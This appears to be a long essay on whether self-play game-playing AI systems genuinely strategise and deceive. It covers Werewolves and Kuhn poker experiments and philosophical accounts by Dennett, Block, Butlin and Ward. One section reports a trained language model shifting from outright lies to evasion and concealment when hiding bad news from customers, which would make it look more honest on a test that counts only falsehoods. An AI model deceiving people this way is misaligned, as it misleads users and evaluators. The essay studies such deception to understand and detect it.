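Researchers also use "self-play" for a different procedure, best known from Absolute Zero (2025). *One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes it as a loop in which a model proposes tasks, solves them and checks the answers. In Absolute Zero, the tasks are about computer code. The proposer has to find problems of the right difficulty. In a later system, SPICE (2025), the proposer receives the highest reward when the solver succeeds half the time.

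The problems get harder as the solver improves, which creates a kind of autocurriculum. But a coding problem doesn't respond to the solver's moves, so the solver never has to consider what anyone else will do. Gains from this method are therefore evidence about reasoning rather than strategic behaviour.

### Hidden-role games

Social-deduction games are closer to what people usually mean by outwitting someone. In Werewolves, two of the six players are secretly werewolves, and each knows who the other is. The werewolves kill a player each night, and each day the surviving players talk and vote to execute a suspect.

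In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolves and two similar games, Undercover and Insider. The model first imitated winning play by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, and then learned from wins and losses. The researchers compared self-play, in which the model controlled both teams, with training in which it played one seat against Gemma, with frozen copies of itself as teammates.

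Over the first 40 updates, self-play raised the model's win rate against Gemma from 56.7% to 68.6%, although the model had not played Gemma during this stage of training. On three games it had not trained on, its win rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.8%. Training collapsed near the 90th update, with the model producing text until it hit the length limit, and restarting did not help. One-seat training did not collapse, and after 180 updates it reached win rates of 81.1% on the training games and 54.4% on the new ones.

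This is the opposite of what SPIRAL and MARSHAL found about fixed opponents. Gemma was also the opponent in the test, which favoured the one-seat model, but that doesn't explain the collapse. Larger teams may make self-play less stable, or the frozen team-mates may have kept the one-seat model's speech intelligible. The figure for new games is uncertain, since a second one-seat run scored only 38.1% at the same point.

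Some of the winning behaviour looks odd. In one game of Werewolves, a villager with the power to inspect other players accused two of them of "pushing for Shirley to be targeted". The other three villagers repeated this accusation word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four then voted out a werewolf. Copying a well-informed team-mate is a sound way to coordinate votes, but it gives little reason to think that each villager had worked out who was guilty.

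### Lying inside and outside the games

He and colleagues also measured how the one-seat model lied. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the one-seat model's speeches. It was told each player's secret role but not which version of the model had produced each speech. They then tested the model on AI-LieDar, a set of 290 conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product it is selling. GPT-6-Luna played the customer and judged the answers.

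| Measure | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Speeches by hidden players* | | | | |
| Accuses a player it has been told is innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| States a fact about the game that it has been told is false | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| *AI-LieDar conversations* | | | | |
| Outright falsehood | 62% | 47% | 40% | 31% |
| Partial lie, such as evading or concealing | 22% | 27% | 39% | 45% |
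| Truthful | 16% | 26% | 21% | 24% |

Reinforcement learning changed the kind of dishonesty more than the amount. False accusations became more common, while false statements that other players could check became rarer. Similarly, outside the games, the model told fewer outright falsehoods and evaded more, while the share of truthful answers did not change significantly after the imitation stage. This is worrying because the model would have appeared to become more honest on a test that counted only false statements.

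The model trained against a fixed opponent, so the result is not direct evidence about self-play. Its skill at staying hidden may also have been specific to that opponent. After 180 updates, its win rate when playing the hidden side had risen from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma, but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played against. An opponent that learned to detect the lies might have forced the model to find more general ones, or made lying ineffective. Ren and colleagues warn that rewards for winning and losing can't control persuasion and deception alone.

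The models trained in SPIRAL and MARSHAL have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest model that He and colleagues trained has 32 billion. The results may not hold for the strongest language models, which start with far more knowledge and skill.

### Written reasoning as evidence of strategy

A language model's written reasoning may not show how it chose its move. If a model writes that its opponent is probably bluffing and then calls, the text could have influenced the call, since the model reads its own reasoning before it chooses. But the model may have settled on the move before writing the explanation. SPIRAL's reward reinforces everything written on the way to a win, whether or not the reasoning contributed.

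The reasoning can also be bad. SPIRAL gives an example of pattern recognition in which the model notes that its opponent held a king in both previous hands of Kuhn poker. Holding a jack, the model concludes that betting "might exploit their aggressive calling pattern". This sounds strategic but is backwards, because a bet with a jack can only win if the opponent folds, so an opponent who calls too often is the worst one to bluff. In another example, the model correctly works out that calling with a jack would lose two chips and folding only one.

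*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models with no special training for poker made moves that matched their reasoning. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B wrote that its hand was weak and that folding was best, then raised. GPT-4.1-mini rated how well the reasoning matched the move in 20 samples from each of five models, on a scale from 0 to 2. The averages ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.88 for OpenAI's o4-mini, so most moves fitted the reasoning. Larger models were generally more consistent. All five are well behind the current best models.

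Consistency is still weak evidence, because an explanation made up to justify a move would also match it. Dai and colleagues trained a model on about 5,000 examples of expert-style reasoning, then with rewards based on regret. Its explanations read more like a professional's, but it still couldn't play accurately. They then let a model consult a poker solver, which worked out the strategy for the model to put into words. Both its play and its explanations became much better.

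A better test would change the reasoning and see whether the move changes too, much as researchers altered activations in Leela's network. Kuhn poker suits this test because the right answers are known. Suppose a model holds a jack after its opponent has passed, and its reasoning includes the sentence "this opponent always folds a queen". The model should bluff. If researchers change only "folds" to "calls", it should pass. They would also need to try irrelevant edits of the same size, since any unexpected wording might change the move. If only the relevant edit changed the move, the model's choice would depend on what it had written about its opponent, which is part of what it means to be strategic in computation. If neither edit changed the move, the move might not depend on the opponent, or the model might be computing it in its activations without using the text.

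## Arguments about whether the strategy is genuine

Even if researchers ran that editing test and found that a model's bluffs depended on what it had written about its opponent, people could still disagree about whether the model meant to mislead anyone. Some philosophers judge by behaviour alone, some by the process that produces it, and others attribute the strategy to the training.

One hand of Kuhn poker is enough to compare these arguments. The responder is a program that learned through self-play to bluff a third of the time when it holds a jack. In this hand it holds a jack and bets, and the opener, who holds a queen, folds.

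### Dennett's intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics. The *design stance* assumes the thing works as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

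Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Someone taking this stance might say that a chess computer leaves a knight alone because it knows that taking it would lose a rook, which it wants to keep. If such explanations reliably predict the computer's moves, then in Dennett's view there is no further fact about whether it *really* knows or wants anything.

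This doesn't make everything a believer. Someone could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but that predicts only that the lectern will stay put, which everybody already knew. The stance is very useful in chess, where a player usually has many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones, and an observer can use it to pick those out without knowing how the player works.

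Dennett also argues that the intentional stance is more than a substitute for knowing the physics. He imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body. They would still miss something real if they did not see that the broker could have placed the same order in countless physically different ways, with the same effect on the market. Similarly, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero have different weights, but anyone who assumes that they want to win can predict that both will usually move a queen out of danger.

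By this standard, the Kuhn poker responder is much like the lectern. After a pass, it bets with every king, no queens and a third of its jacks. That rule predicts its play as well as anything can, so saying that the program wants the opener to believe it has a king doesn't improve the prediction. Pluribus's full strategy is far too large for an opponent to use for prediction, so treating the program as a player who wants chips is often the only practical way to predict what it will do.

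*Agents and Devices* (2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation of the probability, for a given observer, that a system is an agent. That probability depends partly on what the observer already knows. Dennett accepts that people choose which stance to take, but insists that how well the stance works is an objective matter.

The stance sometimes works badly for self-play programs. Someone who adopts it would expect a superhuman Go player to save a large group from a danger that a novice could see, but KataGo let its ring-shaped groups die. Shin Jin-seo took KataGo's strange opening move as an attempt to exploit a human, although the program had no information that its opponent was human.

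Dennett's general reply to failures is that nobody is perfectly rational, and that where the pattern breaks down there may be no fact about exactly what a system believes. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) similarly argues that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories. There may therefore be no answer to whether KataGo "believed" that its ring was safe. This is a reasonable view of the word, but it doesn't help predict which groups KataGo will lose next, and researchers had to train adversaries and examine the network to do that.

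### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that sensible behaviour, however wide its range, is not enough to make a system intelligent. He imagined programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats this after each new remark. Block says that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can answer anything sensibly.

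Block gives a simpler example from chess. Jones, who knows little about the game, plays two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Jones's moves look brilliant in both games, but the grandmasters came up with all of them.

One objection is that nobody could build the conversation machine, which by Block's rough estimate would need $10^{1500}$ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is.

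Dennett responded to an early version of the argument at a conference in 1978. He suggested counting sensible behaviour as intelligent only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block replied that this gives up the original position, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system.

Block is right about that, but Dennett's condition is useful for judging real programs. A complete table for Kuhn poker fits on a postcard, so perfect play there is no evidence of reasoning. By contrast, the Stratego program Ataraxos trained on 163 million games, which included at most 326 million of the more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements of pieces. That is fewer than one in $10^{24}$, so the program cannot have beaten Pim Niemeijer by looking up stored positions.

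If a system plays well in positions it has never seen, it isn't just looking up moves in a table, but it may still be relying on a shortcut. The faulty rule that KataGo may have used to count liberties would also have worked in many new positions. Block says only that the conversation machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, and admits he would like to say more about what a system needs beyond a table.

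On Block's view, it also makes no difference that nobody wrote the bluff into the Kuhn poker program. A conversation machine that came about by cosmic accident would be no more intelligent than one whose replies programmers had entered by hand. But a machine that could learn and solve problems would deserve credit for its intelligence, even though people built it.

### A process that takes account of outcomes

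Several philosophers have tried to say what the right kind of process would be. Patrick Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), starts from a theory by Fred Dretske. Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. On Dretske's theory, the bird's pecking is an action, rather than a mere reaction, if three things are true:

- Some state inside the bird tends to occur when red pellets are in view.
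- The bird has learned to peck when it is in that state.
- It learned this partly because the state goes with red pellets.

Butlin thinks these three conditions are too easy to satisfy. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to answer "panda" because a certain pattern of activations goes with pictures of pandas. It meets all three conditions, but it doesn't pursue any goal. According to Butlin, AlexNet can't use the effects of its answers, because they don't change which picture comes next. A reinforcement learning system's actions do change the situations it will face, and its training can reward an action for leading somewhere useful.

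*Q-learning*, a common method, shows how this works. The program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action, it moves that estimate in the direction of

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the best action there, and $\gamma$ is a number that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose an action currently has an estimate of 2 and earns nothing at once, but leads to a situation worth 10. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the error is $0 + 9 - 2 = 7$, so the action's estimate rises even though no reward has arrived.

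Butlin calls behaviour *instrumental* when a system produces it because it leads to good results over a whole episode. Butlin argues that the capacity for such behaviour makes reinforcement learning systems agents in a minimal sense. A clear example would be a Texas hold'em program that bets early on a weak hand to make a later bluff more believable. The Kuhn poker responder is a doubtful case, because the hand ends after its only decision.

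A more demanding standard requires the system to consider what might happen. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead may reasonably be said to act for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as the essential property of agency. AlphaZero and Ataraxos meet this standard because engineers built search into them. The Generals.io agent meets it only if its network has learned some look-ahead.

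In *Higher Games*, published in MIT Technology Review, Dennett dismisses the complaint that machines don't play chess the way people do, and asks what would count as really playing chess. But a view that judges intelligence by the process behind the behaviour need not require a human process. Block imagines Martians who behave just as people do but have different psychological mechanisms, and he calls them intelligent. The conversation machine fails because of the particular process it uses, not because that process differs from ours.

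A harder objection is that experienced poker players make many bluffs out of habit, without working through the possible replies. If a genuine bluff requires a fresh look at the outcomes every time, many human bluffs are not genuine either. The best answer is probably that the player would reconsider if something important changed, such as if the bet were much larger. On this view, whether a choice is genuinely strategic depends on whether it is sensitive to the reasons for it. Having the right process somewhere inside the system is not enough, because other parts can override it, as later layers did with a correct look-ahead in Leela's network.

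*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes another way to check. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of decisions made without seeing the whole situation. A researcher who knows exactly how a system's internal states change works out whether those states can consistently be interpreted as beliefs that respond to evidence and guide decisions. Nobody has that knowledge of a large network in a usable form, but the proposal makes the question about the system itself, not only about how well observers can predict it.

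### The cuckoo chick

Dennett questioned why Dretske's theory required learning, when evolution can also fit behaviour to circumstances. Butlin partly defends the requirement, arguing that without it thermostats would count as agents, and so would a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

Examples from evolution also suggest that an animal can carry out a clever strategy without understanding it. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. This helps the cuckoo because the other chicks would compete for food, but the cuckoo does not know that. Dennett calls such a reason a *free-floating rationale*. Natural selection favoured cuckoos that behaved this way because they survived more often, and no mind had to represent the reason. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (2022) likewise notes that an agent may be oblivious to the rationale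 for behaviour that it learned rather than planned.

The Kuhn poker program fits this description. Its finished table contains an instruction to bet a third of the time with a jack, but no reason for doing so. The reason comes from training, when bluffing gained value whenever the opener folded queens too often.

However, some self-play training does more than natural selection, which can only favour variants that have lived. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind Pluribus, calculates what actions not taken would have earned, and AlphaZero's training searches through possible moves. If agency is the ability to model the outcomes of one's actions, the training process for the Kuhn poker program comes closer to agency than the table it produces.

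A blog post, *Dan Dennett, “Everybody talks that way”* (2015), objects that free-floating rationales are redundant because adding one to a description of a pattern of behaviour makes nothing more predictable. This is true while circumstances stay the same, but the rationale helps predict what happens when they change.

Bluffing in Kuhn poker stops paying once the bet reaches twice the ante. If the bet rises from one chip to three while the ante stays at one, a trained program should stop bluffing if its training resumes, but if its strategy table stays frozen, it will keep bluffing with a third of its jacks. This is good evidence that, in this case, the reason for bluffing belongs to the training rather than to the finished program.

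There is also a dispute about how exact such reasons are. Dennett thinks there is always some freedom in interpreting nature's purposes, and *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021) disagrees. In the poker case, a bluff might be "for" making queens fold, or "for" winning more chips with kings, since the opener calls a bet made with a king only because it might be a bluff. The training record supports the first interpretation, because the running total for betting a jack counted only the results of hands with a jack. The extra chips that kings won went into a different total and never made the program more likely to bluff.

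The cuckoo shows that selection can produce deceptive behaviour in an animal that has no reasons of its own for it. But evolution also produced people, who do have reasons of their own, so a trained network could have reasons for its strategy or lack them.

### Two definitions of deception

Park and colleagues call a system deceptive if it regularly leads others to believe false things because this helps bring about some result other than accuracy. They deliberately don't require the system to have beliefs or goals. They count Pluribus's bluffs as deception, along with AlphaStar's feints, in which it sent troops to an area as a distraction. They argue that people need to guard against such behaviour whatever philosophers decide about machine minds. They add that some current systems may well have beliefs and goals if these depend only on how internal states function, but acknowledge that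 stricter theories would also require particular kinds of mental representation.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues gave a narrower definition of deception in 2023. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates this definition and tests it on small games.

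One account defines belief and intention by how an agent would act. An agent *believes* a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had seen that the claim was false. Roughly, it *intends* an outcome if it would become willing to switch to another policy once that outcome was guaranteed anyway.

The paper's main example is a war game. An army that has a 90% chance of being strong either defends or retreats, and an enemy who cannot see its strength decides whether to attack. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its strength, which for a weak army is retreating. The enemy attacks only if the army retreats, so a weak army gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would get 3 points for retreating. It therefore defends only to prevent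 an attack, which means it intends to prevent one.

The same steps work for the poker bluff. Suppose the opener calls with only a quarter of their queens, so bluffing earns slightly more than passing. The claim is that the responder has the king.

- **The opener's belief.** The opener folded, as they would have done after seeing a king, and would have called after seeing a jack. They therefore believed the claim, and it was false.
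- **The responder's belief.** The responder could see that the claim was false and still bet, just as it would have with a king. It therefore did not believe the claim.
- **The responder's intention.** If the opener were going to give up the pot anyway, the responder could win it by passing and would have no reason to prefer bluffing. It therefore intended the opener to give up the pot.

The bluff counts as deception under both definitions. The stricter one uses the words "belief" and "intention", but Sahbane and colleagues note that it refers only to behaviour, so it is closer to Dennett's view than to Block's.

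This definition of deception requires the deceiver to be an agent, which it takes to mean a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The frozen table would not adapt on its own, but it would when combined with its training algorithm. Whether the bluff is deception therefore depends on whether "the system" includes the training.

The claim that the opener forms a false belief is also questionable. Before the bet, an opener with a queen should think a king and a jack equally likely. An opener who knows that the responder bluffs with a third of its jacks should put the chance of a king at 75% after the bet, and over many hands this estimate will be exactly right. They may fold without believing anything false. In this hand the bluff moved their estimate away from the truth, whereas a pass would have revealed the jack, but "false belief" is a strong term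 for an accurate estimate of the odds. Park and colleagues' definition has the same difficulty, though it fits DeepNash's bluff in Stratego much better, because the human opponent seems to have been convinced that a Scout was the Marshal.

### If the opponent could see the cards

A person who bluffs in order to mislead will stop on discovering a mirror behind their chair. Would a self-play program stop too?

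In Kuhn poker, an opener who can see the responder's jack will call every bluff, so the responder should stop bluffing. Each bluff then loses two chips, one more than passing would. The responder holds a jack in a third of hands and bluffs with a third of those, so it loses an extra 1/9 of a chip per hand if it keeps bluffing.

The trained table will keep playing the same way, because it has an entry for "I have a jack and the opener passed" but none for the mirror. Ataraxos would probably do the same even though it searches, because it models its opponent as another Ataraxos that cannot see hidden pieces. A program can therefore search through many possible replies without accounting for what this particular opponent knows.

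In Stratego, a clash reveals both pieces, and DeepNash has presumably learned not to disguise a piece that its opponent has already seen. This is weak evidence that it understands why the disguise no longer works, because training would have penalised it for trying. For the same reason, researchers could not find out whether a program understands bluffing by adding a "cards visible" signal to Kuhn poker and training the program until it stopped bluffing, since that would only teach it another rule.

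A fair test needs evidence that the program can take in but has never been trained to act on in this situation. Language models make this easier, because researchers can describe the situation in words. Even then, a model may have read that nobody bluffs with their cards face up. A less familiar version uses the fact that Kuhn poker has only three cards. An opener with a queen who has also seen the undealt king knows that the responder must have the jack. The researchers could deal the model a jack 300 times, 100 with each of these messages:

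| Message to the model | What the opener can work out | Sound number of bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| The opener has looked at their own card again | Nothing new | About 33 |
| The opener has seen your card | You have the jack | 0 |
| The opener has seen the card left in the deck | You have the jack | 0 |

If the model bluffed less after all three messages, it might just have been reacting cautiously to something unusual. If it stopped only after the second, it might have remembered a rule about visible cards. If it stopped after the second and third but bluffed as usual after the first, the best explanation would be that its choice depended on what the opener knew. Researchers could strengthen the case by finding where the model represents the opener's knowledge, altering that representation and seeing whether the bluffs return.

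A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have understood the message. The researchers should first check that the model can identify which card the opener will think it has. If it can but still bluffs, it has the information but doesn't use it.

### Where the positions really differ

The table compares a program that understands the evidence but keeps bluffing with one that stops without any retraining.

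| Position | Keeps bluffing | Stops without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Saying that it wants to mislead gives a wrong prediction here | Saying so gives a right prediction, so there is more reason to say it |
| Block's argument | Nothing follows about its intelligence in general | It might still be using a table, though not if the situation is new to it |
| Butlin's process view | It may still act for reasons in other ways, as a searching program does | Its choice probably depends on a model of the outcome |
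| Free-floating rationale | The reason for the bluff belongs to the training | The program has at least part of the reason itself |
| Park and colleagues | It deceives if it systematically produces false beliefs | The same |
| Ward and colleagues | It deceives only if "the system" includes the training | It meets the requirement that an agent should adapt |

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Park and colleagues call Pluribus deceptive, while someone who reserves the word for beings with intentions would not. Both can agree about every bet Pluribus made, the calculations behind them and the harm that similar behaviour might do elsewhere. They are using the behavioural and intentional senses of "strategic" respectively, and no experiment on Pluribus can settle which sense to prefer.

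Dennett and Block's disagreement is more than verbal, but it mainly concerns imaginary cases. If two systems behaved identically in every possible situation, but one reasoned while the other consulted an impossibly large table, Block would say that only the first was intelligent, even though no test of behaviour could tell them apart. Real programs are finite, and a program that relies on shortcuts will eventually meet a situation where they fail. Both philosophers therefore have a reason to look for such situations.

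The dispute about whether the reason for a trick belongs to the program or to its training has practical consequences. A program that has only inherited the trick will repeat it after it stops working, as KataGo kept building rings for the adversary to capture. A program that has the reason can drop the trick as soon as the opponent sees through it, and may find another way to mislead them without further training.
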